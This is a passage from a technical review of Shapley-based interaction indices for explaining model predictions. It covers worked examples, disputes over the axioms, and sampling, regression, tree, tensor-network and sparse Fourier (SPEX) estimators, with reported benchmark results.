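The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin −1/2, 1/6, 0, and Φ¹ is the Shapley value. At order two, a feature's main effect is therefore its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of all pairs that contain it. The main effect of size is 72.5 − (27.5 + 22.5)/2 = 47.5. When n equals the number of features, the n-Shapley values are the Möbius coefficients.

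The case n = 2 gives SHAP interaction values, which software can compute exactly for tree ensembles. The shap package returns them as a symmetric matrix and splits each pair's score equally between two cells, so the scores used here are the sum of the two. In the film-review sentence that Fumagalli and colleagues examined, the positive contribution of "but" comes from its pairs with "bad" and "enjoyable", which both have strongly positive order-two scores.

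Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) treat the choice of scores as a regression problem in *Faith-Shap*. The **Faith-Shap** scores E(L), for groups up to the maximum order, minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(L)]², with the inner sum over the scored groups L ⊆ S.

The fit must be exact when no features or all features are known. For every other S, the weight μ(S) is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], so very small and very large groups count more. Tsai and colleagues prove that only these weights give a least-squares fit with all four Shapley properties.

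### One game under every index

Suppose a model outputs 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero Möbius coefficient is that of the triple, which equals 1. The table gives each index's scores up to order two.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
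| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

A pair's discrete derivative is 0 when the third feature is removed and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when it is known. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average these two values, which gives 1/2. The Shapley–Taylor formula gives each pair (2/3) × (0/1 + 1/2) = 1/3 and each single feature its Möbius coefficient, which is 0. At order two, the n-Shapley value of a single feature is 1/3 − (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = −1/6.

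Faith-Shap gives each single feature a score a and each pair a score b. The scores must add up to 1, so 3a + 3b = 1 and b = 1/3 − a. The fitted formula then gives a when one feature is known and 2a + b = a + 1/3 when two are known, although the true output is 0 in both cases. With three features, every group of one or two known features has equal weight, so the best a minimises a² + (a + 1/3)². This gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

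All the scores in the table come from the triple, because every smaller group has a Möbius coefficient of zero. Shapley–Taylor divides the triple's effect of 1 equally among the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of that effect, so the pairs alone receive 1.5. Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values also give the pairs 1.5, but they give the single features a total of −0.5. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes Faith-Shap as the Möbius coefficient plus a correction for groups above the maximum order.

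A reader who sees only the Faith-Shap scores cannot tell that the model needs all three features, because a model with pair effects of 1/2 and main effects of −1/6 would have the same scores. The scores also change with the maximum order. A single feature gets 1/3 at order one, −1/6 at order two and 0 at order three.

Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values always agree at order two when there are three features, but they differ when there are more. If a model outputs 1 when all ten features are present and 0 otherwise, the 45 pair scores add up to 5 under the Shapley interaction index, and therefore under the n-Shapley values. They add up to about 2.5 under Faith-Shap and 1 under Shapley–Taylor.

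### When the indices agree

The indices disagree only because they distribute higher-order effects differently. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of functions of at most n features each, then n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n are identical and equal to the model's own components. This holds because each score is the group's Möbius coefficient plus multiples of the coefficients of groups larger than n, and in such a model the coefficients of those larger groups are zero.

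The result holds for marginal removal, or for conditional removal when the features are independent, because conditional removal can make correlated features appear to interact. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the case n = 1 by training an additive model on US census data and estimating its Shapley values with standard software. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

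If exact Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order two differ for the same prediction, the value function must contain interactions of order three or more. Bordt and von Luxburg similarly increase the explanation's order, n, and check whether the scores change. For a random forest that predicted income, the scores kept changing up to very high orders, so an explanation of order two would have attributed a lot of higher-order interaction to pairs and main effects.

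### The dispute over axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the Shapley interaction index because its scores do not add up to the model's output. Their example is a model that adds 1 for each of three features that is present, and a further c when all three are. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, as they expect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. If the main effects are defined as what remains of the Shapley values after the interactions are removed, each equals 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its formula gives 1 − c/6.) The main effects are then negative when c is above 6, even though each feature alone adds 1.

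They also consider a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero and the triple −2, which they find counterintuitive. Each pair gets zero because its interaction is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and the index averages the two. At order two, Faith-Shap also gives each pair zero, while Shapley–Taylor gives each 1/3.

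Tsai and colleagues agree that the scores should add up, but they reject the interaction distribution axiom. They think it favours the largest groups too much, while the scores of smaller groups don't reflect anything that happens in larger contexts. In their example of a team of up to 11 people, one person alone earns nothing, and a larger team earns 1 per person minus 0.1 for every pair, because some pairs do not cooperate. They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person a score of about 1 and each pair about −0.1.

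The joint effect of two people is +1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 with one other person and −0.1 with two or more. The sign of the pair score therefore depends on how the index weights these cases.

| Index | Weight on no others | Weight on one other | Weight on two or more others | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 18% | 16% | 65% | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction index | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
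| Faith-Shap | 5% | 8% | 87% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.2% | 2% | 98% | −0.11 |

Faith-Shap gives each person a score of 0.95, while Shapley–Taylor gives them 0. If each pair reduces the team's earnings by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the full team of 11 earns zero, and every Shapley–Taylor score up to order two is zero. These scores summarize the game poorly because they don't show that a team of five earns 3.

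Kim and Lee favor Faith-Shap because only its scores give the best low-order approximation under the Shapley weights. But those weights are also a choice. Tsai and colleagues define a second index, Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all groups equally and does not satisfy efficiency. R² also weights all groups equally, so Faith-Banzhaf has the highest possible R² for a given order. In the game that needs all three features, its R² at order two is 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Faith-Shap and 0.62 for Shapley–Taylor.

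The Shapley interaction index is still used despite these objections. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) compute it for predictions about molecules in *TN-SHAP-G* and note that the n-Shapley values follow from it directly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. Their survey covers scores for single features, but the argument applies equally to interactions.

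Knowing what the scores are for makes the choice of index less arbitrary. Faith-Shap is the better default for a short formula that should predict the model's output when features are removed. Shapley–Taylor is better if each main effect must equal the change in output from adding that feature alone to the baseline, whatever the maximum order. The Shapley interaction index directly measures how much knowing one feature changes another's Shapley value. A report should name the index and the maximum order, because "the interaction score" alone could mean any of these.

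### What a positive or negative score means

*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) repeats the traditional interpretation that a positive score means features work together like a minimum and a negative score means they act like a maximum. This holds for yes/no features explained at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). In that case, the pair score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for "x₁ and x₂" and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "x₁ or x₂".

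In general, a negative pair score means that, averaged over the contexts the index considers, knowing both features gives a lower output than their separate effects would suggest. The pair can still raise the output. In the "or" example, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the pair score corrects for counting this rise twice. A single feature can also have a negative score without ever lowering the output. In the game that needs all three features, for example, Faith-Shap gives each feature −1/6 to offset the pairs' large scores.

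The sign also depends on which output the analyst explains. In a two-class classifier, explaining the probability of the other class reverses every sign.

In text, a pair score has to be read together with the scores of its words, because a positive pair score can reflect either a reversal of meaning or an overlap between the words. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model's probability that a film review was positive. In a review containing "Never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored 0.818 because together they express praise. The pair "appalling waste" also had a positive score, 0.357, in a review that the model correctly rated as negative. The likely reason is that either word alone makes the review sound bad, so the second adds less.

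### Substitution and switching off

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which two different interactions get the same score. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and average over removed features. For "x₁ or x₂" at the input (1, 1), the pair score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Either feature is enough by itself, so they substitute for each other. For "x₁ and x₂" at (1, 0), the score is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, which is also −0.25, but here x₂ = 0 switches off the effect of x₁.

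To distinguish such cases, Oh compares four model outputs for each feature: with everything known, with only that feature removed, with only that feature known, and with nothing known. These give three effects, averaged over background rows:

- the standalone effect, from adding the feature when nothing else is known;
- the in-context effect, from adding it when everything else is known;
- the effect of all the other features without it.

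The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is the feature's interaction with all the other features combined. Oh then assigns one of six labels:

- **inactive** if the standalone and in-context effects are both negligible;
- **standalone** if they are nearly equal;
- **reversed** if they have opposite signs;
- **amplified** if the in-context effect is larger;
- **redundant** if the in-context effect is smaller and the other features reproduce at least half of what was lost;
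- **gated** if the in-context effect is smaller and the other features do not make up for it.

By default, an effect counts as negligible if it is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. The table applies the rules to x₁ in the two examples above and in two more.

| Model and input | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Effect of x₂ without x₁ | Pair score | Label for x₁ |
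|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "or" at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | redundant |
| "and" at (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | gated |
| "and" at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | amplified |
| "and" at (0, 0) | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | redundant |

A positive score is as ambiguous as a negative one. In the last row, either zero alone makes the output 0, so the zeros substitute for each other and the pair score is positive. The pair score for "x₁ and x₂" is (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), which can be positive or negative, so its sign depends on where the input lies relative to the average as well as on the model's logic.

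Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on simulated data with known rules. The labels were correct for 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. A simpler method, which used only the feature's own score and the pair score, got none right. This comparison overstates the difference because the simpler method could not choose between the two labels, and guessing at random would have got about half right.

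Shapley-based scores also provide the missing information. Oh applied similar rules to n-Shapley values, using the total score of all the other features. Overall accuracy was 84% to 91%, compared with 86% to 88% for the original method. Knowing which feature was the partner, and the sign of its score, raised accuracy to 91% to 94%.

As a rule of thumb, if two features have main effects of the same sign and their pair score has the opposite sign, they probably substitute for each other, unless the pair score is large enough to reverse the effect, as in "never forgot". If the main effects have opposite signs, one feature may be removing the other's effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the first pattern in a random forest that predicts Boston house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative and the pair scores mostly positive, which they attributed to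 correlated features.

On real data, Oh compared pairs of cases in which a feature had nearly identical Shapley values. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of these pairs received different labels. In a model of wine quality, for example, alcohol had Shapley values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted independently in one, while the remaining features amplified it in the other.

In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large standalone effect, averaged over people of all weights. Its interaction with the other features averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 for smokers below 30. The negative figure means that smoking adds less than its standalone effect to the predicted charges of slimmer people, not that it lowers them.

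The labels describe the model's logic, which may not match the relationships in the data. When x₂ was a near-copy of x₁, the trained models relied mainly on one of them, and for the boosted trees, x₂ was labelled inactive instead of redundant in 72% of cases. To find out whether one column could replace another, an analyst should therefore retrain the model without the column to be replaced.

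## Estimating interaction scores by sampling and regression

The indices in the previous section average a group's joint effect over every set of other features that could be known. Computing an exact score generally requires the value of v for every subset of the features. That means 1,024 values for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. At 1,000 model calls a second, 10 features take one second, 20 take 17 minutes and 30 take 12 days. If each value is an average over 512 background rows, 30 features take 17 years. The lower-order Shapley–Taylor scores are an exception because they are Möbius coefficients, which require v only for small subsets.

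With more than about 15 features, analysts usually fix the number of model calls in advance and estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) set up the problem this way in *SVARM-IQ* because running the model is often the slowest step.

### Reusing every model call

An older approach draws random orderings of the features. For the Shapley interaction index, an ordering updates a pair's score only if the two features are next to each other. With 20 features, one ordering takes about 40 model calls and updates 19 of the 190 pairs.

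Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, avoid this waste by rearranging the formula. A score is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, and each of those is a signed sum of values of v. The score is therefore also a weighted sum of the values themselves:

I(S) = Σ γ(|T|, |T ∩ S|) [v(T) − v(∅)], summed over all subsets T.

The weight γ depends only on how many features are known and how many of them belong to S. Suppose a model with 10 features is run with five of them known. In the Shapley interaction index, this output has a weight of 1/504 in the score of every pair with both features known or both removed, and −1/630 in the score of every pair with only one known. A single model call therefore contributes to all 45 pair scores.

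The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on all the smallest and largest subsets, because there are few of them. With 20 features, only 422 subsets have at most two features known or at most two removed.
2. Spend the rest of the budget on random subsets of intermediate size.
3. For each score, multiply every random output by its weight, divide by the probability of drawing that subset, and average the results. Then add the exact contribution from step 1.

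The estimates are unbiased, and quadrupling the number of random subsets halves their typical error. The spread of the terms in step 3 gives a standard error for each score. In the example above, 20 pairs have weight 1/504 and 25 have weight −1/630, so the weights sum to zero. The random draws therefore never change the sum of the pair scores, and the estimated n-Shapley values still add up to the prediction.

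Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment model with 14-word reviews, an image classifier with 14 image regions and synthetic functions of 30 features. It was more accurate than sampling random orderings for both the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index. For n-Shapley values, using only step 1, without the random subsets, gave even better results, so random error can outweigh the information that extra subsets add.

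SVARM-IQ reduces this error by grouping the outputs before averaging them. For each pair of features, it groups outputs by which of the two are known (both, only the first, only the second or neither) and by how many other features are known. With 20 features, this gives 4 × 19 = 76 averages per pair, and every model call updates one of them for each pair. The Shapley interaction index is the four-cell contrast of these averages, with equal weight for each number of other known features. If the output depended only on how many features are known, one output per average would give exact scores, while SHAP-IQ would still have random error.

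### Fitting a formula to masked outputs

Regression is the other main approach. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by fitting an additive formula to the outputs for a random sample of subsets. Faith-Shap scores are regression coefficients by definition, so they need only extra terms for pairs or larger groups. For the Shapley interaction index, nobody knew of a suitable regression until Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, found one that works order by order:

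1. Draw random subsets and run the model on them.
2. Estimate the Shapley values with KernelSHAP.
3. Subtract the additive formula's predictions from the outputs.
4. Fit one score per pair to the remainders. A pair's score has a coefficient of −1/2 if exactly one of its features is known, and zero otherwise.
5. For triples, subtract the fitted pair terms and repeat with one score per triple.

The −1/2 is needed because the Shapley values give each feature half of every pair's score, even when the other feature is missing. In the three-feature house example, the correction lowers the predicted effect of size alone from 72.5 to 47.5, which is closer to the true value of 50.

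If the sample includes every subset, this procedure gives the exact pair scores. Fumagalli and colleagues have no proof that this holds for triples and larger groups, but their numerical tests support it. In models of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices, KernelSHAP-IQ clearly outperformed SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and random orderings. On the 14-word reviews, it was about as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples. Its errors at one order carry over into the next. A simpler version fits all orders at once and does well with few sampled subsets, but its interaction scores don't converge to the correct values.

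The two approaches also need different amounts of computation. A sampling estimator does a small calculation per score for each model call, and SHAP-IQ can update just the scores the analyst wants. A regression must solve for all the scores of an order together and needs at least as many model calls as unknowns. Fumagalli and colleagues found that regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap scores on the reviews, but less accurate on the 30-feature functions.

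Later estimators build on these methods from 2023 and 2024, including those for hundreds of features in the next section.

### Interaction terms improve single-feature scores

Modelling interactions can help even an analyst who wants only Shapley values. An additive formula cannot reproduce interactions, so in a small sample they distort its coefficients much as noise would. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add interaction terms to the KernelSHAP regression and then divide each fitted interaction equally among its features. If the regression includes every group of features up to some order, the coefficients before this division estimate the Faith-Shap scores of that order. If it includes only some of the groups, the estimated Shapley values still converge to the correct ones.

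PolySHAP also explains why paired sampling, a common technique, works so well. In paired sampling, whenever the analyst runs the model on a subset S, they also run it on the complement, the features not in S. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with all pairwise terms on the same sample.

A single interaction of size c between two features shows why. If S contains both features, its complement contains neither, and the interaction makes the two outputs differ by c. If S contains only one of them, the interaction is absent from both outputs and the difference is zero. Two main effects of c/2 would produce the same differences, and c/2 is also each feature's Shapley share of the interaction. An additive formula therefore accounts for pairwise interactions correctly even though it has no interaction terms, but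 an analyst who wants pair scores still has to fit them.

The experiments covered 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features, using 30 inputs per task and up to 20,000 values of v per input. Each additional order of interaction terms reduced the error without pairing, but with pairing the improvement began only with triples. PolySHAP with triples was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. The gains were modest at 60 features or more, because 60 features already have 34,220 triples and the budget covered only a small part of them. Another method, which fits boosted trees to the masked outputs, was comparably accurate overall but did badly on one synthetic task. These results are for single-feature scores and do not show how accurate the fitted interactions were.

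### Exact scores for tree ensembles

Sampling is unnecessary if the model is a tree ensemble and the analyst can read the trees. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) presents TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes exact scores of any order in a single pass through each tree. When a split uses a removed feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

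Suppose a leaf has a value of 100. Half of the training rows take the branch for large houses, and 80% of those then take the branch for good locations. For a large, well-placed house, this leaf contributes 100 if both features are known, 80 if only size is known, 50 if only location is known and 40 if neither is. The contrast is 100 − 80 − 50 + 40 = 10, which also equals

40 × (1/0.5 − 1) × (1/0.8 − 1) = 10.

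A feature that is not on the path to a leaf has a factor of 1 − 1 = 0, so each leaf contributes only to interactions among the features on its path. A path that uses six features involves only 15 pairs, no matter how many columns the table has. TreeSHAP-IQ adds up these contributions over all leaves and trees.

The branch weights amount to another removal rule, so the scores can differ from those under marginal removal. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) developed a method for pair scores in trees that uses marginal removal.

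### Tensor networks

A tensor network represents a very large table as a set of small linked tables. The values of v form a table with 2^d entries for d features. If the features depend on one another in a simple enough way, a network with far fewer numbers can reproduce the table closely. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) presents TN-SHAP, which fits a network to the model's outputs near the input and then computes the scores exactly for the network.

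This avoids listing every subset. Suppose each feature outside a pair is known with probability t. The pair's expected contrast is then a polynomial in t, and its average over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley interaction index. In the house example, the contrast for size and location is 20 without the garden and 35 with it, so the polynomial is 20 + 15t and its average is 27.5, as before. For d features, d − 1 values of t are enough to find the polynomial, so each pair takes 4(d − 1) evaluations of the network.

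The accuracy of the scores depends on the accuracy of the network. If the network's error is at most ε for every subset, the error of a pair score is at most 4ε and that of a triple score is at most 8ε. Heidari and colleagues say that the method can perform poorly where the model's output changes abruptly.

The TN-SHAP paper reports that the method is 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy. On a diabetes dataset, TN-SHAP computed pair scores in 4 milliseconds, compared with 633 for KernelSHAP-IQ with a budget of 1,000. Including each prediction's share of the time spent fitting the network, TN-SHAP took 69 milliseconds, which reduces its speed advantage from about 160-fold to ninefold. The average cosine similarity to the exact pair scores, where 1 means perfectly proportional, was only 0.64 for TN-SHAP and 0.63 for KernelSHAP-IQ. For triples, both methods averaged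 below 0.2. The real datasets in these tests had at most 10 features, so about 1,000 values of v would have been enough to compute the scores exactly.

TN-SHAP-G adapts the idea to graphs such as molecules, using a network with the same connections as the graph. It works best when interactions are mostly between nearby atoms. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, Heidari and Rabusseau found that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer model calls than SHAP-IQ or random orderings. For triples, adding training subsets that differ by two or three connected atoms raised the cosine similarity from 0.48 to 0.91. Fitting the network is slow. In one comparison, a single explanation took 198 seconds, against 12 seconds for an exact method designed for graph neural networks. TN-SHAP-G was faster only for many queries on the same molecule, taking 301 seconds for 50 queries, against 579 seconds for the exact method.

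TT-FSI uses tensor networks to speed up the calculation of exact Faith-Shap scores once all 2^d values of v are available, rather than to approximate the model. Kim and Lee put its practical limit at about 25 features. With 20 features, it computed all scores up to order three in 8 seconds. That time excludes computing the roughly one million values of v, each an average over 100 background rows, so it does not depend on the model.

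### Choosing a method

The table gives rough starting points based on these costs and results.

| Features | Access | Scores wanted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | the trees themselves | any order | TreeSHAP-IQ |
| up to about 15 | queries only | any order | all subsets |
| 16 to 20, fast model | queries only | any order | all subsets, with TT-FSI for Faith-Shap |
| 16 to about 60 | queries only | pairs | KernelSHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ or Faith-Shap regression |
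| 16 to about 30 | queries only | triples | the same, with a much larger budget |
| graph, many queries on the same input | queries only | pairs | TN-SHAP-G |

For a regression, the number of sampled subsets should be several times the number of scores to estimate. Thirty features have 465 single and pair scores, or 4,525 scores once triples are included. Repeating the estimate with new random subsets shows which scores are stable.

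The Python library shapiq implements many of these methods. *shapiq* (2024) lists seven estimators for interactions and seven for single features only. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ work for the Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values and Shapley–Taylor, but for Faith-Shap they estimate only the highest-order scores. KernelSHAP-IQ covers the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values, and a separate regression covers Faith-Shap at every order. The library's exact mode ran out of memory at 16 features when computing Faith-Shap scores in Kim and Lee's tests of version 0.1.1. In 2026, Fumagalli and colleagues said they would soon add PolySHAP, so analysts should check the documentation of their installed version.

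## Finding interactions among hundreds of words or image patches

A 300-word film review contains 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, too many for a regression with a separate score for each group. Three related methods, SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP, can analyse inputs of this size by searching for the few groups that account for most of the model's behaviour, without listing the rest.

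### From a prompt to a value function

The analyst first decides what counts as a feature. In a film review it can be a word. In a prompt assembled from several documents, treating each sentence as one feature keeps the number of features manageable. To remove a word or sentence, Kang and colleagues replace it with the token that stands for an unknown word. They divide each photograph into a 6-by-8 grid of patches and blur the patches they remove.

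For a classifier, v(S) is again a log-odds score. For a model that writes text, the analyst saves the answer to the full prompt and records the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under each masked prompt. If the answer has two tokens and a masked prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the value is (ln 0.8 + ln 0.5)/2 = −0.46. The value measures support for the original answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

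SPEX and ProxySPEX keep each word in about half of their masks, so nearly every masked version of a 300-word review has between 125 and 175 words left. A high R² on these masks shows that the explanation predicts the model's output when about half the words are missing, but it may not predict the output accurately when only one or two are missing.

### Fourier coefficients

Both methods search for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. With n features, the Fourier coefficient of a group T is

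F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over all subsets S.

The sign depends only on whether the mask keeps an even or odd number of the group's features. F(T) is half the difference between the average output for even masks and the average for odd ones.

In the two-feature house example, the average price is 165 with size removed and 225 with size known, so F(size) = (165 − 225)/2 = −30. Similarly, F(location) = −20. For the pair, the even masks, which keep both features or neither, average 200, and the odd masks, which keep only one, average 190, so F(size, location) = (200 − 190)/2 = 5. Apart from the signs, these values match the functional ANOVA effects of 30, 20 and 5 from the earlier example with four equally common houses, because averaging over all masks treats each feature as known half the time.

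Every output is a signed sum of the coefficients, v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), and the squares of the non-constant coefficients add up to the variance of v over all masks. If an explanation keeps only some of these coefficients, its R² is the share of the variance that their squares make up. For the model that outputs 1 only if three features are all present, the seven non-constant coefficients all have size 1/8. Dropping the coefficient for the triple gives an R² of 6/7, or 0.86, the same as Faith-Banzhaf at order two.

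Noise affects Fourier coefficients less than it affects Möbius coefficients. Suppose each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The Möbius coefficient of a five-word group adds and subtracts 32 outputs, all from prompts with at most five words left, so its error is about 5.7σ. Running the model on other masks doesn't reduce that error. A Fourier coefficient averages every output the analyst has collected. With 10,000 outputs its error is 0.01σ, or 0.32σ after multiplying by 32 to match the scale of the five-word Möbius coefficient. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier method of searching for Möbius coefficients, from *Learning to Understand*, fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

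An analyst can convert the results afterwards:

m(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S), summed over all groups S that contain T.

For size, this gives −2 × (−30 + 5) = 50, as in the earlier table. Similar formulas give the Shapley and Banzhaf indices. The conversion to Möbius coefficients requires the coefficients of all larger groups, and it multiplies errors by 4 for a pair and by 32 for a group of five. Converted scores for large groups can therefore be inaccurate even when the surrogate's R² is high.

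### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for the first assumption. It pooled the interactions from 20 inputs for each of several pairs of language model and dataset, and found that a few were large and the vast majority were close to zero. But many small interactions can add up to a sizeable part of the output, so a plot of sorted interaction sizes is no substitute for measuring R².

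The search starts with masks chosen to mix coefficients. For example, suppose four words A, B, C and D have the binary codes 01, 10, 11 and 01. The search runs the model on only four of the 16 possible masks. One mask removes every word, and the other three keep A, C and D; B and C; and A, B and D. Adding and subtracting the four outputs in the pattern of the Fourier formula gives four numbers, called bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of all groups of words whose codes combine to the same result. Codes combine digit by digit, with two equal digits giving 0 and two different digits giving 1.

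| Bin | Groups whose coefficients it adds together |
|---|---|
| 00 | the empty group, AD, ABC, BCD |
| 01 | A, D, BC, ABCD |
| 10 | B, AC, CD, ABD |
| 11 | C, AB, BD, ACD |

If only one coefficient in a bin is large, the bin is approximately equal to it. We can find its group by repeating the four masks with A removed where it was known and known where it was removed. This shift changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains A. A second shift does the same for B. If bin 11 changes sign both times, the large coefficient belongs to AB. If it changes sign only for A, the group is ACD; if only for B, BD; and if for neither, C.

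This toy version uses 12 of the 16 possible masks, so it saves little. The saving comes with longer inputs, for which SPEX works as follows:

1. Give each word a random code of b binary digits. The codes define 2^b masks and as many bins.
2. Repeat these masks under a set of shifts, each of which reverses many words at once. The change in a bin's sign shows whether the group contains an odd or an even number of those words.
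3. Decode the pattern of signs in each bin to identify the group, and average the bin's values, with the signs undone, to estimate its coefficient.
4. Do all of this with C independent sets of codes. Whenever one set reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the bins that contain it in every set, and try to decode those bins again. Stop when nothing new appears.

Testing 100 words one at a time would take 100 shifts. SPEX needs only about t·log₂(n) because it takes its shifts from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communications. The code's standard decoder then recovers the group from the signs. The other coefficients in the bin can make some signs wrong, and decoding is certain to succeed only if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, the decoder is guaranteed to handle up to three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group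 of five. SPEX improves on this by also trying alternatives for the least certain signs.

The repeated subtraction in step 4 is called message passing. It helps when two large coefficients share a bin, because subtracting one leaves the other by itself in the bin.

Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. For n = 100, the approximate number of masks is

C · 2^b · t · log₂(n) = 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500.

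They list 31,488 masks (3 × 256 × 41) for inputs of 93 to 215 features. BCH codes come only in certain lengths, and the shortest suitable one here has 40 shifts. The unshifted masks add one more set, making 41. Doubling the input length adds only about five shifts, so inputs of 974 to 1,992 features take 43,008 masks.

The method depends on sparsity. If 100 large coefficients are spread at random over 256 bins, each has roughly a 68% chance of being alone in its bin, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three sets. With 1,000 large coefficients, the chance of being alone in at least one set falls to about 6%, which leaves message passing with very few isolated coefficients to start from. Increasing b helps, but each extra digit doubles the number of model runs.

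### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text datasets. Sentiment consists of 160 film reviews, which a small classifier called DistilBERT rates as positive or negative. The other two contain 100 question-answering examples each, and for these they used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that generates text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting. The features are words, except in HotpotQA, where they are sentences.

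The table gives the average R² on new random masks. The additive column shows the better of two formulas without interactions, and the last column shows Faith-Banzhaf scores of order two, where Kang and colleagues could compute them.

| Dataset and length | SPEX | Additive | Order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
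| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beat the additive formulas at every length. Its advantage over pairwise scores was small or absent at 32 to 63 features, so its main benefit there is speed. On the short HotpotQA prompts, though, pairs reached 0.63, triples 0.77 and groups of four 0.84, which suggests that pairs alone miss a good part of how the model combined the sentences.

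On the longer questions, SPEX left roughly 35% to 50% of the variance unexplained. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it kept an average of 82 coefficients. Others may also matter, but SPEX may have failed to separate them with 256 bins per set.

Shapley values did much worse on this measure, with an R² of −17 for the longest reviews. They must add up to the output for the intact text, and Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are not designed to predict the output for other masks.

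For inputs of moderate size, Kang and colleagues suggest listing all groups up to some small order and fitting their Fourier coefficients directly with a penalised regression, which is simpler than the full search. They found that this typically gave a higher R² than the Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf regressions.

### Human-marked sentences and the altered trolley problem

HotpotQA also marks the sentences a person needs to answer each question. One question is which day of the week a magazine comes out, with the magazine identified only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. A reader has to connect a sentence about the award with one about the magazine. For each question, Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest groups and calculated the share of each group's sentences that were marked. The average share was higher for SPEX than for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf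 of order three. They reported a lead of 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504, although all the rates were well below 50%.

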